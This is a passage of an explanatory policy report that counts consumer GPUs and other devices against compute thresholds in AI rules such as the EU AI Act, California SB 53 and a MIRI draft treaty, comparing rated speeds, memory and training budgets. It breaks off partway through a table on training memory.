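# How Many Consumer Devices Exceed Given Levels of Computing Power and Memory

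## What is being counted, and which rules make the count matter?

Consumer computing devices include the gaming graphics cards, laptops, workstations, consoles and phones that people buy for their own use. Many contain processors that do the same kind of arithmetic as the machines companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI), but more slowly and with less memory. In 2023 governments began to adopt AI rules that apply above a stated amount of computing, set so high that only very large training runs and data centres come near it. If developers could train or adapt capable models on weaker hardware, a rule meant to control those models would need a lower threshold, closer to the capacity of equipment in people's homes. There is no official count of how many devices would exceed each lower threshold.

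The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion operations per second. A rule covering every device at least that fast would apply mostly to data centres, since few people have any reason to keep such a chip at home. If the threshold were a twentieth of that speed, roughly that of a mid-range gaming card, the same rule would also cover devices in homes, and inspectors would need a list of households as well as companies.

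Any figure for the size of that list is an estimate. Makers publish specifications and market researchers publish shipments, but a card sold in 2019 may no longer be in use. The count that matters is the installed base, meaning all devices still in use, rather than the number sold in a year. Estimates of the installed base have to combine shipments, surveys and specifications, and they need low and high values as well as a central one.

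### Operations, speed and memory

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a device's speed, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

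A chip's speed multiplied by its running time gives the total number of operations it performs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, which has a speed of 312 TFLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and a thousand perform about 1.9 × 10^23. One H100 performs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. These are upper limits, because a real training run achieves only a fraction of the speed on the maker's datasheet, called its utilisation.

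Memory is a constraint separate from computing power. A model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the processor needs in memory it can access at full speed. On a graphics card, this is the card's own memory. On a unified-memory computer, such as one of Apple's Macs, it is a pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. A slow device can compensate by running longer, but running longer helps much less when the device's memory is too small to hold the model.

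The count also depends on whether the device must train, fine-tune or run the model. Training adjusts a model's weights using a large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on narrower material. Its least demanding common form, adapter fine-tuning (LoRA), trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. Running a model, or inference, means computing an output from a user's input without changing the weights. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent of the computing used in the original large training run, according to Heim and Koessler, and a single response takes far less still. So a device that could never train a given model may still be able to fine-tune it, and a weaker device may still be able to run it.

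### The six levels

A faster device does not always have more memory, so each level counts only devices that meet a minimum for both. The last column of the table shows how long a device with the minimum speed would take to perform 10^22 FLOP if it ran continuously at its full rated speed. That is the lowest training threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

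| Level | Minimum speed (TFLOP/s) | Minimum usable memory (GB) | Speed in H100-equivalents | Shortest time to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 80 | 1 | 4 months |
| 2 | 200 | 32 | 0.2 | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 100 | 16 | 0.1 | 3.2 years |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 0.05 | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 0.02 | 16 years |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | 0.005 | 63 years |

Level 1 is the H100 itself, and the mid-range gaming card from the opening example falls at about Level 4. An H100-equivalent is a speed expressed as a multiple of one H100's speed. Because a device must meet both the speed and memory thresholds for a level, a laptop with 64 GB of shared memory and a speed of 30 TFLOP/s is at Level 5, even though it has enough memory for Level 2.

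The count is cumulative. A device that passes Level 2 also appears in the totals for Levels 3 to 6, because a rule that starts at a given level covers everything above it. The difference between adjacent totals is the number of devices a legislator would add by lowering the rule's threshold one step.

### Training runs, single devices and collections

A computing threshold can apply to a training run, a single device or a collection of devices in one place, and public discussion often fails to distinguish between them.

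A training-run threshold applies to the total FLOP used to train one model. It binds the developer, and 10^25 FLOP counts the same whether it comes from a few thousand fast chips or many more slow ones. A device threshold applies to one piece of equipment based on its speed, its memory or both, regardless of how its owner uses it. A collection threshold applies to the combined equipment at a site. Heim and Koessler distinguish collection thresholds from training thresholds because collection thresholds concern possession of computing infrastructure, which its owner can use to run models as well as to train them.

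The choice affects enforcement. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many operations were used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. A device's speed and memory, by contrast, are listed on its datasheet. But a device threshold treats a card used to render games the same as one used to train models.

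One can convert between the three, given some assumptions. The total FLOP of a run equals the number of devices, times their speed, times utilisation, times the length of the run in seconds. For a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, 10^25 about 3,200, 10^24 about 325, and 10^22 just over three. The 10^22 run would take about 64 gaming cards at the Level 4 minimum of 50 TFLOP/s, or more in practice, because this figure ignores the performance lost when slow links join many small devices. Consumer hardware therefore begins to matter for runs near 10^22 FLOP, since 64 cards would fit in a modest room. A 10^26 run would take 640,000 cards, which nobody is going to assemble.

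### The rules and their numbers

| Rule or proposal | What the threshold measures | Number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training run | 10^25 FLOP | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training run | 10^26 operations | Enacted in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training run | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Collection | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
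| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Training run | Approval from 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Proposal only |
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Collection | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal only |

Under the EU's AI Act, whose current wording appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's *General FAQ* also gives a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as the sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose, which brings lighter documentation duties.

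According to the European Commission, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A single device at the Level 4 minimum would need about 21 years at full speed to perform that many operations, so an ordinary hobbyist would not reach the threshold.

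These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The EU adopted a regulation amending the Act on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. It also directs the Commission to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary, so the threshold can change without new legislation.

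California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report on a new model and report critical safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework. On the natural reading of the definition, a person who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model at home does not inherit its total and become a "frontier developer", because the definition refers to computing that "the person has used, or intends to use".

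The California Legislature also included a finding in the statute that is directly relevant to lower thresholds. It declared that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and call for additional legislation. However, the scheduled reviews are meant to keep the definition applied to models at the frontier. The California Department of Technology must advise whether to update it by 1 January 2027 and each year after that, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Because the largest training runs are growing, these reviews are more likely to lead to a higher threshold than a lower one. State officials have proposed stricter duties for AI companies and their models, but these are not law. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is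 getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came before all of these. It required companies to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also set a threshold for computing clusters, which Ansari gives as a capacity above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That capacity equals about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed, or two million devices at the Level 4 minimum, so the only official American threshold for computing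 clusters was far above anything a consumer could own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it.

The draft treaty of November 2025 sets much lower thresholds, which Scher and colleagues offer as examples. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. To make the limits verifiable, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and allow collections of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take at least two years to perform a prohibited run. About 317 devices at the Level 4 minimum have the same combined speed, so no ordinary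 household comes close, though a large gaming café or a former cryptocurrency mine might. Scher and colleagues concede that political will for the treaty is lacking and that advances in AI methods would make it less effective.

None of these instruments contains a threshold for single devices. The nearest existing example comes from trade law. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, which it defines by their performance. These export controls govern where a seller may send a chip and place no obligations on an American who buys one to keep at home. They also illustrate a weakness of device thresholds. As Ansari points out, the controls cannot by themselves prevent a restricted buyer from combining many weaker chips.

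### Where consumer devices stand

No enacted AI-safety rule yet covers a person merely for owning a gaming card, laptop, console or phone. This exclusion is largely deliberate in the policy literature. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean data-centre-grade hardware, and its first recommended safeguard is to exclude small-scale computing from governance.

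Whether that exclusion can last depends partly on how far the computing needs of capable models fall. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower thresholds, because developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations. But better algorithms and cheaper hardware also let less wealthy developers reach any fixed threshold, so the requirements burden more people and oversight costs more, which they see as a reason to raise thresholds. The second reason is hard to weigh without knowing how many people are involved. For consumer hardware, a count of devices at each level provides that number for thresholds lower than any now in force.

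## How can such different devices be measured on one scale?

The RTX 5090, a top gaming card that Nvidia released in 2025, has at least six official speeds. Buyers see the highest one, which Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page gives as 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. The card's rated speed, which decides its place in Levels 1 to 6, is 209.5 TFLOP/s, a sixteenth as much. Both figures are correct, but they refer to different kinds of arithmetic. The H100, a data-centre chip, reaches 990 TFLOP/s on the same arithmetic as the rated speed, so the gaming card is about a fifth as fast. Comparing the card's headline figure with the H100's 990 TFLOP/s would make it seem more than three times as fast.

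### Why one card has several speeds

Part of the difference comes from the number format. A processor can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits mean less precision, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. But shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, sometimes use 8-bit numbers for part of the work, and often compress a finished model to 4-bit numbers to run it.

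Comparisons that mix number formats can mislead even specialists. "Huang's law", a claim about how quickly Nvidia's chips improve, is based on comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that this makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it does when the format stays the same.

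Speed also depends on which circuits perform the calculations. A graphics card has thousands of general shader units, which Nvidia calls CUDA cores. Games use them to compute things like the colour of each pixel. Each shader unit performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, which counts as two operations. The RTX 5090 has 21,760 shader units running at 2.407 billion cycles per second, so its shader speed is 21,760 × 2 × 2.407 billion, or 104.8 TFLOP/s.

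Matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, multiply grids of numbers at once. Nvidia's first version, from 2017, could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Training and running a model consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so the speed of these units matters most for AI.

Rated speed leaves out the sparsity doubling because ordinary training rarely produces the pattern of zeros it requires. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The chip then finishes in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. Nvidia's specification page for the H100 gives the 16-bit matrix speed only in doubled form, 1,979 TFLOP/s. *Otus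 Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a research machine with 108 H100s, gives the undoubled figure, 989.4 TFLOP/s.

Finally, a matrix multiplication adds up long lists of products, a step called accumulation, and a chip can keep the running total in 16 or 32 bits. With a 16-bit total, small products can be lost to rounding once the total has grown large, so training normally uses 32 bits. Nvidia's gaming cards do 16-bit matrix arithmetic at half speed when the total has 32 bits. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a report on training language models with RTX 5090s, describes this as an artificial limit.

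Nvidia's *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025), the technical paper on this generation of gaming cards, lists the headline speed and the speed at each step below it.

| RTX 5090 speed | Number format | Running total | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure, with sparsity | 4-bit | 32-bit | 3,352 |
| Without sparsity | 4-bit | 32-bit | 1,676 |
| 8-bit matrix speed | 8-bit | 16-bit | 838 |
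| 16-bit matrix speed | 16-bit | 16-bit | 419 |
| **Rated speed** | 16-bit | 32-bit | **209.5** |
| Shader speed | 16- or 32-bit | not applicable | 104.8 |

Halving 3,352 four times gives 209.5. The 4-bit speeds already include a 32-bit running total, because the half-speed limit affects only the card's 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Rated speed is a good basis for comparing cards, but a card can exceed it in training by doing some of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Luo and colleagues sustained a median of 238 TFLOP/s per RTX 5090 while training a model with two billion parameters, above the card's rated speed of 209.5 TFLOP/s. They did 72 per cent of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, at which the card reaches 419 TFLOP/s when it adds up the results in 32-bit, and the rest in 16-bit numbers. The theoretical maximum for that mixture is 1 ÷ (0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5), or about 327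 TFLOP/s, so the cards achieved 73 per cent of it. At 238 TFLOP/s, one card would perform 10^22 FLOP in about 16 months, compared with 18 at its rated speed. The H100 is also twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit, so the RTX 5090 remains about a fifth as fast.

### What shader speeds hide

The wrong figure can easily get into policy. In an online debate about how many chips a person should be allowed to own without monitoring, one participant put the RTX 5080, the next card down from the 5090, and the H100 both at about 50 TFLOP/s, and concluded that the main difference between them was memory, 16 GB versus 80 GB.

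The figures were roughly right for shader units. The RTX 5080's shaders reach 56.3 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's datasheet lists 51 TFLOP/s for the H100 that plugs into an ordinary expansion slot (PCIe) and 67 for the faster version built for dedicated servers (SXM). But on matrix units, when multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping a 32-bit total, the RTX 5080 reaches 112.6 TFLOP/s while the two H100s reach 756 and 989, making the data-centre chip seven to nine times as fast. The participant later acknowledged overlooking the H100's advantage in low-precision arithmetic.

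The mistake is hard to correct with a single factor because the ratio of matrix speed to shader speed varies widely. Rated speed is twice shader speed on every gaming card in Nvidia's paper, from the RTX 3070 of 2020 to the RTX 5090, but about 15 times shader speed on the server version of the H100. The RTX 5090 would seem 1.6 times as fast as an H100 if they were compared by shader speed alone.

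The same debate included an error in the other direction. The proposal described advanced AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, but it was comparing them with the computers' main processors, and most of a home computer's capacity for AI is in its graphics processor. One of the people who had worked on the proposal replied that the gap between an H100 and the best consumer graphics cards was probably less than tenfold. Rated speeds support this, with the H100 4.7 times as fast as the RTX 5090 and 6 times as fast as its predecessor, the RTX 4090.

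### Sixteen devices compared

The table places data-centre chips, a workstation card and gaming cards on the same scale. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read its memory.

| Device | Class | Rated speed (TFLOP/s) | Usable memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Data centre | 989.5 | 141 | 4,800 | 1 |
| H100, SXM | Data centre | 989.4 | 80 | 3,350 | 1 |
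| H100, PCIe | Data centre | 756 | 80 | 2,000 | 2 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation | 503.8 | 96 | 1,800 | 2 |
| A100 | Data centre | 312 | 80 | 2,000 | 2 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 209.5 | 32 | 1,792 | 2 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 165.2 | 24 | 1,008 | 3 |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 112.6 | 16 | 960 | 3 |
| RTX 4080 | Gaming | 97.5 | 16 | 717 | 4 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | Gaming | 87.9 | 16 | 896 | 4 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 80.2 | 12 | 504 | 4 |
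| RTX 3090 | Gaming | 71.2 | 24 | 936 | 4 |
| RTX 5070 | Gaming | 61.7 | 12 | 672 | 4 |
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 58.3 | 12 | 504 | 4 |
| RTX 3080 | Gaming | 59.5 | 10 | 760 | 5 |
| RTX 3070 | Gaming | 40.6 | 8 | 448 | 5 |

The gaming figures come from Nvidia's architecture paper and the H100 figures from its datasheets, with the sparsity doubling removed. Luo and colleagues compiled the figures for the H200, the A100 and the RTX PRO 6000 from Nvidia's documents. The Level 1 minimum of 990 TFLOP/s is the H100's speed rounded up, so the H100 and H200 count as meeting it.

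Several cards are close to a boundary. The RTX 5090 has exactly the 32 GB that Level 2 requires. The RTX 4080 misses Level 3 by 2.5 TFLOP/s, and a version sold with a 3 per cent faster clock would qualify. Lowering the minimum speed from 100 to 95 TFLOP/s would move every RTX 4080 into Level 3. Memory can matter more than speed. The RTX 3080 is slightly faster than the RTX 4070 but falls to Level 5 because it has only 10 GB.

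The RTX PRO 6000 shows how much of the difference between classes is a commercial decision. Nvidia bases both its RTX PRO workstation cards and the RTX 5090 on the GB202 chip design, yet the RTX PRO 6000's rated speed is 2.4 times that of the RTX 5090. The RTX PRO 6000's 4-bit speed is four times its 16-bit speed, as the number formats alone would predict. The ratio is eight for the RTX 5090 because of the half-speed limit.

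A product name may not be enough to place a device on the scale. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, a third-party catalogue, has two entries for the laptop version of the RTX 5090, both with 24 GB of memory. The 95-watt version has a shader speed of 44.4 TFLOP/s and the 150-watt version has 57 TFLOP/s. Doubling those figures, as for other Nvidia gaming cards, gives rated speeds of about 89 and 114 TFLOP/s, which puts the slower laptop at Level 4 and the faster one at Level 3. Someone using a survey that records only the name of the graphics processor cannot tell the two apart, and would also have to avoid confusing either one with the desktop card, which is at Level 2.

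The table contains only Nvidia hardware. The same steps work for AMD's graphics cards, but Macs, consoles and phones are harder to convert. Console makers usually advertise shader speed, and phone makers usually advertise the 8-bit speed of a neural processor. For Macs, measured training speeds can replace the missing 16-bit matrix rating.

Memory bandwidth does not affect a device's level, though it strongly affects how quickly the device can run a model. To produce each word or word fragment for a single user, the processor typically has to read all the weights it is using from memory. If those weights occupy 10 GB, an RTX 4070 can produce at most about 50 fragments per second, an RTX 5090 about 179 and an H100 about 335. Ranking cards by bandwidth can also give a different order from ranking them by rated speed. For example, the RTX 3090 has a lower rated speed than the RTX 5070 Ti but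 can read its memory faster.

### How many gaming cards equal 16 H100s?

The draft treaty limits unmonitored collections to 16 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues define as 989 TFLOP/s each, for a total of 15,824 TFLOP/s. At 209.5 TFLOP/s each, 75 RTX 5090s would stay under the limit and 76 would exceed it. Those 76 cards would draw about 44 kilowatts at full load, not counting the computers that hold them. The same limit corresponds to 32 RTX PRO 6000s or 257 RTX 5070s.

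*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) implies a much lower number. It equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s, so about 48 cards would match the limit of 16 H100s. The ratio fits the RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the 2022 generation, but by rated speed it would take 96 RTX 4090s to reach the limit.

The two results differ by a factor of two because Baker and colleagues counted 8-bit integer operations without sparsity, and Nvidia's half-speed limit does not apply to integer arithmetic. An RTX 4090 performs 660.6 trillion such operations per second, a third of the H100's 1,979 trillion, but its rated speed is a sixth of the H100's. The newer RTX 5090's speed relative to the H100 also doubles when measured in integer operations.

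| Basis of comparison | 16 H100s have | RTX 5090s needed | RTX 4090s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | 15,840 TFLOP/s | 76 | 96 |
| 8-bit integer speed | 31,664 TOPS | 38 | 48 |
| Shader speed, 32-bit | 1,072 TFLOP/s | 11 | 13 |
| Memory of any type | 1,280 GB | 40 | 54 |

Rated speed is the better basis for a rule about training, since developers train mainly with floating-point numbers and 32-bit totals. The 8-bit comparison is better for a rule about running models, though even that may understate the newest cards. The RTX 5090 can also work in 4-bit numbers, at 1,676 trillion operations per second, while the H100's specifications list nothing shorter than 8 bits. If each chip used the fastest format it supports, 19 RTX 5090s would match 16 H100s. If a treaty set a limit in H100-equivalents without fixing the number format and the accumulation precision, inspectors would disagree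 about whether 19 RTX 5090s exceeded the limit or 75 were within it.

Baker and colleagues use their ratio to argue against low limits. They point out that to verify how anyone uses tens of AI chips, inspectors would also have to verify that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. The argument still holds when the measure changes, since even 96 cards can be bought on the open market.

### Speed and memory, or speed or memory

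At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a card with 32 GB of memory can hold at most 16 billion parameters, and fewer once the model is running or training, because both need extra space. Adding a memory test to a speed test can make a rule narrower if it joins the tests with "and", or much broader if it joins them with "or".

Levels 1 to 6 require speed *and* memory. A rule that required speed *or* memory would cover every device that passed either test:

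number covered by "or" = number passing speed + number passing memory − number passing both.

Of the 11 gaming cards in the table, three meet the Level 3 threshold for speed (100 TFLOP/s) and six meet the threshold for memory (16 GB), including all three fast cards. An "and" rule, which requires both, therefore covers three models. An "or" rule, which requires either, covers six, adding the RTX 4080, the RTX 5070 Ti and the RTX 3090. The difference would be far larger among computers with unified memory, because an "or" rule at Level 3 would cover any laptop with a 16 GB shared pool, however slow its processor.

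According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), US export controls already define advanced chips by any one of three criteria: total performance, performance density or marketing for data-centre use. The formula for total performance, which Scher and colleagues reproduce, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so quoting a speed in a shorter format gives no advantage. The RTX 5090 scores 6,704 whether one uses its speed of 1,676 at 4 bits or 838 at 8 bits. The problem of accumulation remains, because the card's rated speed at 16 bits gives only half that score. Baker and colleagues list high-end gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 among the edge cases that any definition of an AI chip has to settle.

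*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) proposes covering any cluster of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either memory or speed. The memory limit is 1,280 GB (16 times 80 GB) and counts only high-bandwidth memory, the expensive kind in data-centre chips that is stacked close to the processor and connected to it through a very wide interface. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues now also includes a limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory in its definition of a covered cluster.

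Gaming cards use a cheaper kind of memory, called GDDR, so they add nothing to a total that counts only high-bandwidth memory. Rahman's definition covers hardware that exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit, so 76 RTX 5090s would still be covered because of their speed. If the definition required both, no number of gaming cards would be covered.

Counting every type of memory would have the opposite effect. In 2025, Apple sold a desktop, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of unified memory. Three with that much memory would have 1,536 GB in total, exceeding a limit of 1,280 GB. Even at 50 TFLOP/s each, the three together would have less than 1 per cent of the speed of 16 H100s. An office with 81 ordinary laptops, each with 16 GB of unified memory, would also exceed the limit, even if no one there had trained a model.

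## What can a device at each level train or fine-tune?

Speed is the main limit on training a model from scratch, while fine-tuning is limited mostly by memory. A gaming card that would need centuries to train a modern small model can fine-tune it overnight if the model fits in the card's memory.

### Ninety days of training

The number of operations a device can put into a model is its training budget:

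training budget = rated speed × utilisation × time.

At 40 per cent utilisation, a device with the Level 2 minimum of 200 TFLOP/s would perform about 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP in 90 days (200 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds). An RTX 5090 at full load for 90 days would use about 1,240 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

A developer can spend a budget on a larger model or on more training text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token costs about six operations per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and four go into working out how to change the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses this count, which gives

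training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates how to divide a given computing budget between model size and training data to produce the best model. By one of its methods, the best use of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP is to train a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. Interpolating between its estimates gives a model size for each level.

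| Level | FLOP in 90 days | Best model size (parameters) | Memory to train it fully (GB) | Minimum memory at this level (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 4.9 billion | 78 | 80 |
| 2 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.2 billion | 36 | 32 |
| 3 | 3.1 × 10^20 | 1.6 billion | 26 | 16 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 billion | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 0.7 billion | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 0.4 billion | 6 | 8 |

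The memory figures assume 16 bytes per parameter, which full training usually requires. At Levels 2 to 5, a device with the minimum memory is fast enough to train a slightly larger model than its memory can hold.

Forty per cent utilisation is a mid-range assumption. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent on recent Nvidia data-centre chips, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. Single gaming cards can reach much higher utilisation. The software for training on consumer cards described in *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) used between 59 and 81 per cent of an RTX 4090's 16-bit speed, depending on model size. Reasonable low and high values are therefore 20 and 70 per cent, which put the Level 2 budget between 3.1 × 10^20 and 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

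### What those budgets would have bought

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could write fluent paragraphs but was unreliable at almost everything else. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) estimates GPT-2's training text at 28 billion tokens, by comparison with GPT-3's. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so this implies that training took about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is within the 90-day budget of a Level 3 device. The estimate is rough, and some others are about ten times higher.

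Matching GPT-2 now takes less computing. Andrej Karpathy maintains nanochat, an open-source project for training small chatbots cheaply, which scores models by their average result on 22 tests. In January 2026 a nanochat model passed GPT-2's score after 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP of training, which took three hours on eight H100s, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Mintlify. Those figures imply a utilisation of 50 per cent. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as putting the cost at about $73, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 itself. By mid-March the record training time had fallen to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot.

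The next table shows how long one device at the minimum speed would take to repeat several training runs at 40 per cent utilisation, if it had enough memory.

| Model | Training FLOP | One Level 2 device | One Level 5 device |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, January 2026 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 6 days | 63 days |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | about 2.5 × 10^20 | 36 days | 1 year |
| BERT-Large, 2018 | 5.3 × 10^20 | 77 days | 2 years |
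| GPT-3, 6.7-billion version | 1.2 × 10^22 | 5 years | 48 years |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.4 × 10^22 | 21 years | 210 years |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 × 10^23 | 75 years | 750 years |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 670 years | 6,700 years |

The figure for BERT-Large, an early Google language model, comes from the GPT-3 paper. The figure for the smaller GPT-3 comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *UberWeb* (2026) gives the last three figures, all for models that anyone can download.

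Newer models take more computing to train for their size because developers train them on far more text. Llama-3.2-1B is less than a sixth the size of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 but took more than four times the computing to train, since Meta used about nine trillion tokens and OpenAI used 300 billion. A smaller model takes less computing to run, and those savings can make up for the extra training. But the extra training also means that people couldn't train the small models they run at home on their own devices.

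Training Qwen3-8B took more than 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. The treaty would prohibit repeating that run, but people could still use existing models and train them further, up to a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

### How long to reach 10^22 FLOP?

The treaty's lower threshold, above which a developer would need approval, is closer to what consumer hardware can do.

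| Level | One device at 20% utilisation | At 40% | At 70% | Devices needed to finish in 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 years | 10 months | 5 months | just over 3 |
| 2 | 7.9 years | 4 years | 2.3 years | 16 |
| 3 | 16 years | 8 years | 4.5 years | 32 |
| 4 | 32 years | 16 years | 9 years | 64 |
| 5 | 79 years | 40 years | 23 years | 161 |
| 6 | 320 years | 160 years | 91 years | 643 |

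Scher and colleagues chose their limit on unmonitored hardware with this threshold in mind. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, or in 18 days using 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent. Operations on shorter numbers count in full under the treaty, which counts every operation in the format the developer used, or the 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

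MIRI's companion piece to its treaty, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, says that 10^22 FLOP is too high for hobbyists to cross by accident. The arithmetic supports this for anyone with one card. Someone who meant to cross it could do so in 86 days with sixteen RTX 5090s, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and no slowdown from communication between the cards. The cards would total 3.4 H100-equivalents, well under the treaty's limit of 16, though they would draw about 9 kilowatts, excluding the computers around them.

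Careful use of 8-bit arithmetic shortens these times considerably. At the 238 TFLOP/s per card that Luo and colleagues sustained, 16 RTX 5090s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 30 days. Schultheis and Alistarh project that four RTX 4090s in one workstation could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks. That training run would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and at the same pace the workstation would pass 10^22 in about 28 weeks. They extrapolated from much shorter runs, the longest on 30 billion tokens, but their projection suggests that an enthusiast could cross the threshold within a year on gaming cards from 2022.

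Scher and colleagues accept that people could use undeclared chips to train models with 10^22 FLOP. They consider models trained at that scale with current methods innocuous so far, and rely on the much longer time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP as the barrier.

### What has to fit in memory

To train a model, a device has to store several more numbers for every weight than it does to run one. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing the memory needed for training, gives the standard count for Adam, the most common method of updating weights, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it:

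| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, which indicates how the weight should change | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight, so that tiny changes do not vanish in rounding | 4 |
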